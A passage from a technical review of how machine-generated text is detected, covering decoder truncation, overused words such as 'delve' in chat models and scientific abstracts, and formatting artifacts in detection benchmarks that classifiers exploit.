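The size of the missing tail is easier to establish than its role in any particular detector. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garces Arias, Sapargali and colleagues (2026) counted how many human-written tokens a truncating decoder would have removed at their positions. They took 5,261 English passages of fiction, Wikipedia articles and news, and scored segments of up to 256 tokens with five open models: GPT-2 XL, Qwen2 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Falcon 2 11B.

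To measure detectability, Garces Arias and colleagues generated more than 1.8 million continuations of the same prompts, using six open models and 59 decoder settings. They then trained small classifiers on just two features:

- **Predictability** is the average log probability of the tokens under a separate model, OPT-2.7B.
- **Lexical diversity** measures how rarely a passage repeats itself. It multiplies together the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are distinct, then multiplies the result by 100. If the shares are 0.90, 0.98 and 1, the score is 88. Human passages averaged about 94.

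The table compares the share of human tokens that each setting excluded with the classifiers' AUC on text generated at that setting.

| Decoder setting | Human tokens excluded | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 1 | 49.5% | 0.988 |
| Top-k, k = 5 | 25.0% | 0.957 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% | 0.929 |
| Top-k, k = 20 | 13.0% | 0.929 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% | 0.955 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.6 | 28.7% | 0.978 |
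| Nucleus, p = 0.8 | 15.6% | 0.961 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 8.0% | 0.949 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 3.9% | 0.935 |

At common settings, the decoder would have ruled out between about 4% and 18% of what people wrote. With nucleus sampling, the excluded share was always smaller than the nominal 1 − p. At p = 0.9, it was 8.0% instead of 10%, as one would expect if the nucleus usually holds more than p of the probability. Ravfogel and colleagues found the opposite with OPT. They tested different models on individual sentences, and the shorter context might explain part of the difference.

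The excluded tokens mostly come from content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives. In a closer look at 600 passages with three sizes of GPT-2, top-k sampling at k = 10 excluded tokens from content words about 3.5 times as often as tokens from function words, such as "the" and "of". Rates were highest for adverbs, verbs and adjectives, each above 50%. The rates are probably so high because these models were smaller than the ones in the main test.

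Two features were enough for detection in most cases. The best classifier, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), had an average AUC of 0.974, and a logistic regression reached 0.968. These scores make detection look easier than it is, because the researchers trained a separate classifier for each combination of model, collection and decoder setting, so each one was tested only on the kind of machine text it was trained on.

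The random forest's AUC varied with the decoder:

- **Beam search: 0.997.** This method tracks several possible continuations at once and keeps the most probable.
- **Contrastive search: 0.981.** This method chooses among the top k tokens and penalises those that would make the text repetitive.
- **Temperature sampling: 0.957.**
- **Nucleus sampling: 0.956.**
- **Top-k sampling: 0.948.**

Garces Arias and colleagues attribute these scores to what they call the truncation blind spot, the tokens that suit the context but are too improbable for the decoder to choose. The nucleus results fit this account, since AUC generally fell as the decoder excluded fewer human tokens. The top-k results fit less well, because AUC fell at first but rose again between k = 20 and k = 50, even though the decoder was excluding fewer human tokens. Temperature sampling is a bigger problem for the account because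 it removes no tokens, yet its text was as easy to detect as text from nucleus sampling. The predictability feature does not distinguish the effect of a low temperature from that of a missing tail.

The most direct test of the explanation compared nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 with other truncation rules, some of which remove only tokens below a probability floor. For Qwen2 7B, four settings excluded fewer of the tokens in human text than nucleus sampling. The fewer they excluded, the harder the generated text was to detect, with AUC falling by up to 0.16. This is good evidence that the excluded tokens affect detection, at least for that model. For GPT-2 XL, the results were mixed, and some of the alternatives made the text easier to detect.

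All of these rules select tokens by probability, so they cannot separate a rare word that fits from one that does not. Finlayson and colleagues instead use a known limitation of the softmax layer to prove that certain tokens could really occur in a context, however low their probability. Their method did better than threshold methods when decoding was close to greedy, though they describe their experiments as pilots.

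The first version of *The Truncation Blind Spot*, from March 2026, attributed most of the variation in detectability to truncation settings and said that neither model size nor architecture correlated strongly with it. Its results support a weaker claim. Average AUC varied about as much between models (0.048, from 0.945 for Falcon 2 to 0.993 for Llama 3.1) as between decoders (0.049). In a separate analysis, non-transformer models were easier to detect by 0.18, a larger difference than either. A revised version accepts that both the decoder and the model contribute.

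Still, the two features separated human and machine text similarly for every open model. A random forest trained only on text from GPT-2 XL, pooled over all the decoder settings, had an average AUC of 0.949 on five newer models, compared with 0.950 for classifiers trained on each model's own text. The same features also identified text from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, both now outdated, with an AUC above 0.98. But the study did not control how those two systems were trained or decoded, so truncation may not be the reason.

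## Word frequencies and vocabulary

Truncation removes tokens one position at a time, but over a whole text it changes how often each word occurs. A detector can pick up that change by counting words, without a language model.

### OpenAI's word-count baseline

OpenAI published its word-count classifier for GPT-2 text as a baseline and invited others to improve on it. The classifier is a logistic regression that uses TF-IDF, a scheme that gives more weight to words and word pairs found in few documents. Clark, Radford and Wu list its accuracy for the four sizes of GPT-2 in their notes on the detector.

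| GPT-2 parameters | Untruncated | Top-k, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 88.3% | 96.8% |
| 355 million | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| 774 million | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 74.3% | 92.7% |

Untruncated text from the two larger models was harder to detect, probably because a better model's word frequencies are closer to human ones. Model size made little difference under top-k sampling. Clark and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the columns to parts of speech. Top-k text has too few proper nouns and too many pronouns, because words like "he" and "it" are often among the 40 most likely next tokens and a particular name rarely is.

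Counting words also worked better than a threshold on the total probability of the text, which reached only 83% to 85% accuracy on top-k samples in the tests by Solaiman and colleagues. The threshold also has to change direction with the decoder, because top-k text was more probable than human text and untruncated text was less probable.

The baseline needs long texts that resemble its training data. Accuracy was about 15% lower on documents of 500 characters, roughly a long paragraph. On top-k text from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 70.2%. Clark and colleagues attributed about half of that drop to the reviews being shorter.

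### How small differences add up

No single word has to be very revealing for this to work. If a detector starts from even odds and treats words as independent, the log odds of machine authorship are

log odds = Σ count(w) × ln(p_M(w) / p_H(w))

where p_M(w) and p_H(w) are the frequencies of word w in machine and human text.

Suppose pronouns make up 50 of every 1,000 words in machine text and 40 in human text, while proper nouns make up 40 in machine text and 50 in human text. All other words are equally common in both. Each pronoun then adds ln(50/40), or 0.223, to the log odds that a passage is machine-written, and each proper noun subtracts the same amount. A typical 100-word machine passage has five pronouns and four proper nouns, so its log odds are 0.223, or odds of 1.25 to 1. A typical 1,000-word machine passage has ten more pronouns than proper nouns, so its log odds are 2.23, or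 odds of about 9 to 1.

Individual passages vary around these typical counts, but the expected difference grows in proportion to passage length, while the random variation grows only with the square root of length. If every word were an independent draw, the sign of the sum would correctly classify about 63% of 100-word passages and 85% of 1,000-word passages. This calculation uses only two groups of words, whereas the OpenAI baseline could use thousands of separate words and word pairs.

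Words in real texts are not independent. A biography of a woman contains many instances of "she", whether a person or a model wrote it, so word counts vary more in real texts than in the example. Logistic regression partly corrects for this by fitting all the weights together.

### Why top-k sampling distorts word frequencies

A word's frequency in generated text is its average probability over all positions. For example, a surname might have a probability of 0.2 at five positions out of 10,000 and 0.0001 at all the others. It would appear about twice under untruncated sampling, once at the five positions where it is likely and once somewhere else. Top-k sampling removes the second appearance because the surname is outside the top k there, so its frequency falls by about half. The lost probability goes to tokens in the top k, which are more often common words.

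The effect is most extreme at the start of a text. If GPT-2 begins without a prompt, its probabilities for the first token are always the same, so top-k sampling with k = 40 starts every text with one of the same 40 tokens. Ippolito and colleagues found that fine-tuned BERT could classify two-token texts with about 90% accuracy in this case. When they started each machine text with one token from a human text, accuracy fell to about 65%, because the first token no longer distinguished machine texts from human ones and the 40 candidates for the second token varied with it. At 192 tokens, the priming token still lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points.

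Other decoders left much weaker cues at the start of a text. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.96 chose the first token from about 3,000 candidates, and BERT's accuracy on the shortest unprompted texts was about 55% for both nucleus and untruncated sampling.

Ippolito and colleagues also report that top-k sampling puts up to 80% of its probability on the 500 most common tokens, while the same share is spread over at least 1,100 tokens in human text and with the other decoders. The body of their paper describes this as a property of top-k text in general, but the graph's caption limits it to the first generated token. The measurement must come from texts with a priming token, since unprompted ones have only 40 possible first tokens. It is good evidence of distortion near the start of a text, but it does not establish the same figures for the rest.

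The word-count classifier gives broader evidence because it uses the whole passage. Its accuracy was far higher on top-k text than on untruncated text, but on nucleus text it was 60%, close to the untruncated result. A small fixed k therefore distorts word frequencies much more than nucleus sampling with a high p. Ippolito and colleagues cite earlier work in which the smallest GPT-2 needed a k of about 1,000 to use rare words as often as people do.

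### Vocabulary diversity under different decoders

Dubois and colleagues measured these changes on a newer model. They took 2,000 human texts from 11 domains and had Llama 3.2 3B write counterparts from the same prompts under 37 decoder settings. Because the model and prompts stayed the same, the differences between settings come from the decoder. Besides perplexity, two of their measures are especially useful here:

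- **MTLD** (measure of textual lexical diversity) is the average number of words a text runs before the share of distinct words falls below 0.72. A span ends, for example, when only 17 of its 25 words are distinct.
- **The Zipf exponent** describes how quickly frequency falls from common words to rare ones. If α is the exponent, the word at rank r has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/r^α. With α = 1.2, the tenth most common word is about 16 times rarer than the most common one, and with α = 1.4 it is 25 times rarer.

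| Source of text | MTLD | Zipf exponent | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 94.6 | 1.20 | 14.3 |
| Untruncated sampling | 121.4 | 1.12 | 38.1 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 28.2 | 1.40 | 2.6 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 7,081 | 0.95 | 7,049 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 51.0 | 1.27 | 5.0 |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 81.7 | 1.23 | 11.1 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | 102.5 | 1.17 | 73.7 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.5 | 28.8 | 1.39 | 2.7 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 83.7 | 1.19 | 19.1 |
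| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 428.2 | 1.10 | 107.6 |

A low temperature and a small nucleus have almost the same effect. Both produce a narrow vocabulary dominated by the most common words. Untruncated sampling produces a more varied vocabulary than people use. The vocabulary of human text falls between these extremes, close to that of nucleus sampling at p = 0.95.

Even a mild repetition penalty raises MTLD to more than four times the human level, as it discourages even words such as "the", which people cannot avoid repeating. At high temperatures, MTLD reaches the thousands although the texts averaged about 400 tokens, because the usual formula extrapolates when a text ends before its share of distinct words has dropped. Such values mean that the text hardly repeats any words. Dubois and colleagues describe much of this output as nonsensical.

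The perplexity averages are less reliable than the other two columns. With top-k sampling, perplexity was 16.0 at k = 50 but only 9.6 at k = 75, even though a larger k allows less probable tokens. A few very strange texts probably raised some of the averages.

Eta sampling, which removes only tokens below a probability floor that varies with the model's uncertainty, produced the text closest to human writing. At its mildest setting, the text had an MTLD of 93.5, a Zipf exponent of 1.18 and a perplexity of 17.4. However, MTLD and the Zipf exponent don't measure which words a text uses, so a passage could match human writing on both and still use "delve" far too often.

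### Favoured words in chat models

In chat models, this cue is mostly the overuse of particular words. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of news sentences written in 2020 and 2021 and compared the first 12 tokens of each continuation with what the human author had written. In 100,000 English sentences, forms of "emphasize" appeared in 16 of the human continuations and 5,180 of the model's.

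By the log-odds formula, one "emphasize" adds about 5.75 to the log-odds of machine authorship, as much as 26 pronouns in the earlier example, which multiplies the odds by about 314. Its absence multiplies the odds by 0.95, which is almost no evidence of a human author. These figures probably overstate how well the word would work elsewhere, because Juzek used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and so exaggerates even a slight preference for a word. The preference itself is widespread, though, since verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused content words in 24 of the 34 languages.

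The words that models overuse depend on the kind of writing. *Antislop* (2025) compared 67 models with a human baseline, and "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5% of the models. Most of the other words on its list, such as "muttered", "gaze" and "grinned", are typical of fiction.

Words typical of machine-generated text have become more common in scientific writing. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) examined 15.1 million PubMed abstracts. For each word, they extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict the share of 2024 abstracts that would contain it, then compared the prediction with the actual share. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted. "Potential" was already common, so its ratio was small, but the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage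 points higher than predicted.

Kobak and colleagues counted 454 excess words, meaning words used more often than expected, in abstracts from 2024, compared with 190 in 2021, at the height of the pandemic. The 2021 words nearly all concerned subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024, 379 of the excess words were style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs. The researchers combined the style words to estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts. This method needed no labelled machine text, so an unrepresentative choice of models or prompts could not bias the estimate.

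The true share was probably much higher, according to Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts in their collection contained the word "these", against an expected 33%. The difference of 17 points is a lower bound on model use, but some abstracts that a model edited would have contained "these" anyway. If β is the share of abstracts written with a model's help, then

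observed share = (1 − β) × human share + β × model share

The model share cannot exceed 1, so β is at least (0.50 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 25%. To tighten the bound, Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers that contained any of a large set of marker words, because nearly every paper edited by a model should contain at least one. Their estimate for December 2025 was 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers.

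That estimate relies on a straight-line forecast of how people would have written without language models, which becomes less certain each year. The estimate roughly matches a 2025 survey in which over 70% of researchers said they used a model for help with writing.

Even with an effect this large, the method cannot identify individual papers written with a model's help, because a third of abstracts would have contained "these" without it.

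### Where the preferences come from

Language models often favour words that are not the most common in ordinary text. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees. When asked only to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time, although it ranked 113th in general frequency among the 122 different answers. The models' top answer was the word with the highest general frequency in only 14 of the 96 categories.

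The decoder is not a likely explanation either. Parikh requested a temperature of 1, although some providers may have ignored the setting.

The remaining possible cause of the overuse of words like "delve" is the training that turns a language model into an assistant. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) found no evidence that model architecture, algorithms or training data caused the overuse. Their results were consistent with a role for human feedback, which is used to train a model towards responses people prefer.

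A follow-up by Juzek and Ward (2025), *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared two versions of Llama 3.2 3B on continuations of scientific abstracts. The base version used forms of "underscore" 4.3 times per million words, and the version trained as an assistant used them 124.9 times. Of the 814 words that the assistant used significantly more often than the base model, 813 were also more frequent than in the human-written originals. This is strong evidence that assistant training creates these preferences, but it doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback, because the assistant had also gone through instruction tuning.

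To test human feedback directly, Juzek and Ward asked raters to choose between two versions of an abstract, one with many of the favoured words and one with few. Raters chose the version with more of them 52.4% of the time. The reported significance test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent. A regression that allows for differences between raters and abstracts gives the same average, but its reported z-score tests that average against zero instead of 50%. The implied standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is consistent with no preference. When the pair contained "nuanced", the word that had increased most, raters chose the version with more favoured words 46.6% of the time.

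Parikh's results suggest an earlier stage. Three open models with published checkpoints moved most towards the shared answers during supervised fine-tuning on example responses, and changed little in later stages. One-word answers differ from word choice in prose, so the two studies may be measuring different things.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case where the developers could inspect the reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problems. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

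The habit was rewarded in answers written with the personality prompt, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without it. OpenAI also found many examples containing the words in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. A preference that begins with a reward can therefore reach a later model through the example responses it is trained on, which makes it hard to attribute the overuse to one stage of training.

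### How quickly the favoured words change

Some of the best-known marker words have already become less common. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) gives the share of abstracts in MDPI journals that contain each word.

| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enhance | 3.2% | 4.9% | 8.9% | 11.6% |
| robust | 1.7% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
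| underscore | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| crucial | 3.5% | 5.8% | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| delve | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| thus | 4.6% | 4.5% | 3.9% | 2.6% |

Words that have declined, such as "thus", can also become evidence of human authorship. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li et al., 2026) found 199 words that declined after 2022 in 2.5 million full papers, including plain ones such as "good", "show" and "happen". Another 796 words surged, and 71 rose and then fell, as "delve" did. Most words that became popular with chat models have therefore lasted longer than "delve".

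Newer models use different words, which explains part of the turnover. According to *Beyond Via* (2026), they have stopped using "delve" and "intricate". Authors may also delete words that have become notorious. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) searched for the small set of common words that best separated recent engineering abstracts from those of 2022. For 2024, the set was "enhance", "employ", "address", "impact", "utilize" and "within". For 2025, only "enhance" and "address" remained, and "offer", "demonstrate" and "insight" were added.

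The timing also varies by language. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), the Korean abstracts showed no change in 2023 and began to shift in the second half of 2024, a year after the English abstracts of the same articles.

Human word use may be changing too. In Juzek's news collection, the 20 words that GPT-4.1 mini overused most became more frequent in 26 of the 34 languages between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. The average change was a 15.1% rise, compared with a 4.5% fall for matched words that the model did not overuse. Some of the increase may come from journalists using chat models and some from people picking up the words themselves, but word counts cannot separate the two. If people are adopting these words, a detector trained on human writing from before 2022 will increasingly mistake their prose for machine-generated text.

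## Cues from how the dataset was assembled

Predictable wording, missing tokens and favoured words come from a language model or its decoder, but a detector can also learn cues that come from how its dataset was assembled. Researchers usually take human texts from websites, archives or converted files, and request machine texts directly from a model. The two groups may therefore differ in spacing, punctuation and layout. Readers would hardly notice these differences, but a classifier can use them to separate the groups almost perfectly. Differences in genre can cause the same problem, as they probably did for GLTR, but formatting is easier to study because researchers can change it without changing any words.

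### A classifier that ignores the words

Voznyuk and Grabovoy measured how well a classifier could perform using only surface features. They collected ten sets of English scientific documents from six published resources. Three of the resources are related: the M4 collection, a SemEval-2024 competition built on it, and a COLING-2025 competition that extended the same data. Each supplied one set of arXiv abstracts and one of peer reviews. The other four sets are paper introductions from IDMGSP, separate sets of computer science and physics abstracts from GPABench2, and computer science abstracts from CHEAT.

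Their classifier, which they call a surface probe, is a logistic regression on 27 features:

- four measures of size, such as the number of sentences
- four measures of word shape and variety, such as average word length
- ten rates of punctuation marks
- four formatting rates: line breaks, runs of spaces, curly quotation marks and em dashes
- five other rates, such as digits and capital letters

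None of these features identifies a word, although average word length partly reflects vocabulary. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained and tested the probe within each set, then repeated the test after normalising the format. They normalised it by replacing every line break or run of spaces with a single space, and curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones.

| Documents | Probe, macro-F1 | Probe after normalising, macro-F1 | Four formatting rates only, AUC |
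|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024 arXiv | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 |
| M4 arXiv | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 |
| COLING-2025 arXiv | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 |
| M4 peer reviews | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.822 |
| SemEval-2024 peer reviews | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.709 |
| COLING-2025 peer reviews | 0.854 | 0.839 | 0.708 |
| IDMGSP | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 |
| GPABench2 computer science | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 |
| GPABench2 physics | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.524 |
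| CHEAT | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 |

The probe scored between 0.833 and 0.997. Normalising lowered its score by 0.20 to 0.27 on the three arXiv sets and by almost nothing on the others. In GPABench2 and CHEAT, formatting alone was barely better than guessing, so the probe must have relied on other features, such as word length.

On the arXiv abstracts, the probe scored higher than the competition winners, who reached 0.975 accuracy at SemEval-2024 and 0.831 macro-F1 at COLING-2025. This comparison favors the probe, which was trained and tested on the same kind of document. Both competitions held back many subjects and language models for the final test, according to *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a report on a related competition.

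### Line breaks and double spaces in arXiv abstracts

The human arXiv abstracts kept the line wrapping of their source files. Their median line length is 76 characters, which suggests the traditional 80-column limit. The machine abstracts came straight from a model and have a median line length of about 480 characters. The table gives the share of abstracts that contain each kind of spacing.

| Collection | Double space, human | Double space, machine | Line break, human | Line break, machine |
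|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 100% | 2.2% | 100% | 53.1% |
| SemEval-2024 | 100% | 2.0% | 100% | 66.3% |
| COLING-2025 | 4.3% | 6.8% | 90.6% | 26.3% |

The double spaces had almost disappeared by 2025, but the line breaks remained, and the four formatting rates still gave an AUC of 0.943. Each release reused human texts from the one before, so a processing decision made for M4 affected two later competitions.

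M4 also contains each human arXiv abstract about five times, once for each language model, so its 15,000 human records contain only about 3,000 different texts. These duplicates did not noticeably inflate the scores. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy kept all copies of a text together in either the training or the test data, macro-F1 changed by about 0.005 on average.

In IDMGSP, by contrast, 24% of the machine-written introductions contain line breaks and none of the human ones do. A detector that has learned to associate line breaks with human authors should therefore mistake those machine-written introductions for human writing.

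### Changing the format but not the words

The probe reveals a cue in the data, but a particular detector may not use it. To test whether a detector does, Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave machine-written documents the formatting of human ones, an edit they call a format counterfactual. For each set, they measured the human documents' line lengths and how often double spaces, curly quotation marks and dashes occurred. They then replaced each machine document's formatting with formatting that matched these measurements. A program checked that the letters and digits had not changed.

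Any edit might disturb a detector, so they also needed a placebo. They repeated the procedure on the same documents with the formatting typical of machine texts. If a detector responds to human formatting in particular, the counterfactual should change more decisions than the placebo. The share of correct decisions reversed under a formatting profile θ is

R(θ) = (1/|T|) Σ 1[D(impose(x, θ)) = human]

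net reversal = R(θ_H) − R(θ_M)

T is the set of machine documents that the detector labelled correctly before the edit, D is the detector's decision, and θ_H and θ_M are the human and machine profiles. For each document x in T, the term in the sum is 1 if the detector labels the edited document human and 0 otherwise. If human formatting reverses 110 of 200 correct decisions and machine formatting reverses 10, the net reversal is 0.55 − 0.05, or 50%.

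A detector that misses most machine texts may catch mainly those with the most machine-like formatting. Human formatting would change those documents most, which could inflate the net reversal. Voznyuk and Grabovoy therefore prefer a measure that covers the full set M of machine documents and uses the detector's score s, which runs from 0 for human to 1 for machine:

score shift = (1/|M|) Σ [s(impose(x, θ_M)) − s(impose(x, θ_H))]

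They define it as the drop in score under the counterfactual minus the drop under the placebo, but the original score cancels out.

### Three public detectors

They applied this test to three public detectors, none trained on the ten sets. All three are among the 12 detectors that Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared in *RAID*, which introduced a benchmark of more than six million machine-generated texts.

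- **The HC3 detector** is a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on human and ChatGPT answers to about 27,000 questions.
- **OpenAI's GPT-2 detector** is a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on GPT-2 text.
- **RADAR** is a larger language model trained against a paraphrasing model, which learned to fool it while RADAR learned to recognise the paraphrases.

Each cell in the table gives the net reversal, followed by the score shift.

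| Documents | HC3 detector | GPT-2 detector | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024 arXiv | 45.3%, +0.200 | 34.3%, +0.137 | 17.7%, −0.006 |
| M4 arXiv | 57.9%, +0.267 | 23.0%, +0.121 | 5.4%, −0.019 |
| COLING-2025 arXiv | 42.3%, +0.207 | 34.7%, +0.138 | 11.5%, +0.013 |
| IDMGSP | −33.9%, −0.171 | −0.5%, −0.005 | 3.5%, +0.046 |
| CHEAT | −1.6%, −0.010 | 0.4%, 0.000 | 0.0%, +0.001 |

On the arXiv sets, the HC3 detector caught only 32–44% of the machine-written abstracts, or 159 to 222 documents per set. Human line wrapping reversed 42–58% of these correct decisions, after subtracting the placebo's effect. The paper's abstract reports that 20–27% of decisions were reversed, but that range matches the mean score shift of 0.20 to 0.27.

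IDMGSP is a useful control because its line breaks are in the machine texts. If the way documents entered T had caused the high reversal rates, they should have been positive there too. Instead, the machine formatting reversed 41.8% of the HC3 detector's correct decisions and the human formatting only 7.9%. On CHEAT, where the two classes have nearly the same formatting, the two profiles had similar effects. These results are strong evidence that the HC3 detector treats line breaks as a sign of human authorship. The evidence is weaker for the GPT-2 detector, whose score barely changed on IDMGSP.

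RADAR's average score shift on the three arXiv sets was −0.004, and Voznyuk and Grabovoy conclude that it does not rely on formatting. Some of its decisions did change, though it had correctly labelled only 113 to 167 machine abstracts per set. Shifts in opposite directions could also cancel out to give an average near zero. RADAR clearly depends on line wrapping much less than the other two. In the RAID tests, however, it caught only 14.1% of machine-written film reviews.

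All three detectors used the cue in only one direction. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave human documents the formatting of machine texts, no detector changed more than 2% of its correct decisions. The line-break feature in the earlier logistic regression example works similarly, because its weight has no effect on a passage without line breaks. A general bias toward the label "human" may also contribute, since the detectors labelled more than 95% of human documents correctly.

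The RAID tests provide independent evidence about the HC3 detector, which caught 44.8% of machine texts before Dugan and colleagues added paragraph breaks and 5.2% after. RADAR's detection rate rose from 70.9% to 73.7%. The rate for the GPT-2 detector the same size as the HC3 detector fell only from 59.1% to 56.9%, so the GPT-2 detector's sensitivity may be specific to wrapped lines or to the arXiv abstracts.

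### Why the tokenizer matters

A network can learn from line breaks only if its tokenizer, which converts text into tokens, preserves them. Voznyuk and Grabovoy fine-tuned two models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3, on each set. RoBERTa's byte-pair encoding preserves line breaks and repeated spaces, while DeBERTa's tokenizer, SentencePiece, discards line breaks and reduces a run of spaces to one.

Suppose an abstract has two spaces after "The graph is small." and a line break in the middle of the next sentence. RoBERTa receives different tokens for this version than for the same words on one line with single spaces. DeBERTa receives identical tokens for both, so it cannot learn to use the difference.

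| arXiv abstracts | Probe | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | Probe after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.687 | 0.746 |
| SemEval-2024 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.711 | 0.729 |
| COLING-2025 | 0.951 | 0.995 | 0.773 | 0.752 |

RoBERTa scored at least as high as the probe, while DeBERTa scored about the same as the probe did without its formatting cues. The tokenizer probably explains most of the difference, although Voznyuk and Grabovoy accept that a larger or better-tuned DeBERTa might have scored higher. Someone comparing the two networks only by their scores on this benchmark would conclude that RoBERTa was far better at recognising machine-written science. Voznyuk and Grabovoy know of no benchmark in this area that documents which kind of tokenizer it favours.

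### Repairing the training data

RoBERTa's high scores did not carry over to other documents. After training on any of the three arXiv sets, it scored 0.333 on each of the four sets outside the M4 family, which means it gave every document the same label.

Normalising the format before training raised the average on those four sets from 0.333 to 0.652. The detector trained on COLING-2025 abstracts scored 0.744, the one trained on SemEval-2024 scored 0.680, and the one trained on M4 scored 0.530, which is still poor. Without the easy formatting cue, RoBERTa had to learn other features of the same texts, and some of these worked on other datasets.

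Averaged over all ten training sets, the benefit was much smaller. RoBERTa's score on other sets rose from 0.662 to 0.692, while its score on the kind of data it was trained on fell from 0.981 to 0.907. The gap narrowed from 0.320 to 0.216, but more than two-thirds of that change came from the lower score on familiar data. Most of the sets had little formatting to remove, so normalising them made little difference. On CHEAT, for example, the score on familiar data went from 0.958 to 0.964.

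Voznyuk and Grabovoy also tried keeping the formatting but giving less weight to training examples that the probe found easy:

weight = 1 − p

Here p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Before rescaling, an example with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.5, and one with p = 0.99 has a weight of 0.01. The method is meant to focus training on examples that the shortcut does not solve. On the arXiv sets, however, the shortcut solves almost every example, so nearly all of them lost their influence. On SemEval-2024 abstracts, both networks gave every document the same label.

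Overall, reweighting lowered RoBERTa's score on familiar data from 0.981 to 0.836 and left its score on other sets almost unchanged, at 0.657. Where the probe was less certain, reweighting helped slightly. For example, detectors trained on GPABench2 computer science abstracts improved from 0.733 to 0.748 on other sets, though a gain that small could be due to variation between training runs.

### What the probe cannot predict

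The probe takes little compute, and Voznyuk and Grabovoy recommend publishing its score with every new benchmark. They found a rank correlation of 0.94 between its scores on the ten sets and the HC3 detector's net reversals, where 1 means the two lists have the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The probe therefore predicted well where formatting would affect that detector.

The probe's score did not predict how much performance a detector would lose on other sets. The correlation was −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten sets. The four formatting rates alone did no better, at −0.24.

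This result and the benefit of normalising seem to conflict because they come from different tests. A detector trained on one arXiv set is also tested on the other two, where line breaks still distinguish human from machine text, and this raises its average. Detectors trained on sets without a formatting cue may fail to transfer for other reasons, for example because they rely on one model's vocabulary. A low probe score therefore rules out some surface shortcuts but does not guarantee that a detector trained on the data will work elsewhere.

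### A smaller effect in RAID

Dugan and colleagues reported in 2025 on a competition that used the RAID benchmark. The best entries detected more than 99% of machine texts while mislabelling 5% of human ones. When the organisers inspected the data, they found line breaks in human abstracts that the machine abstracts lacked, and that every machine-written recipe had numbered steps while no human recipe did.

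They removed the most obvious cases by hand and trained a RoBERTa detector on both the original and cleaned data. Its score fell from 92.67 to 89.67 after cleaning, a drop they describe as small but significant. They do not establish whether formatting explains the high scores in the competition.

The effect is much smaller than in the arXiv sets, perhaps because RAID combines eight kinds of writing and the report gives examples from only two, abstracts and recipes. If the whole drop came from those two, it would be about 12 points in each, assuming the eight kinds count equally. Cleaning by hand may also have missed some cues.

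Formatting may matter more for some detectors than the average suggests, judging by the HC3 detector's results on RAID. To keep its false positive rate at 5%, Dugan and colleagues set its cut-off at 0.007 for abstracts and 0.998 for recipes. It caught 72.3% of the machine abstracts but only 5.9% of the machine recipes. A detector that treats line breaks as a sign of human writing would behave this way, since they appear in the human abstracts and probably in the numbered steps of the machine recipes. Neither RAID paper tests this explanation, and abstracts and recipes differ in many other ways.

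### Source and layout in a Russian corpus

Line wrapping is easy to remove once someone notices it, but a collection can contain many other traces of its sources. Kirichenko (2026) documents several in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, a study of 1,882 Russian texts. Four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, wrote 1,079 of them. The other 803 are human texts published before 2022, including journalism, fiction, science and translations.

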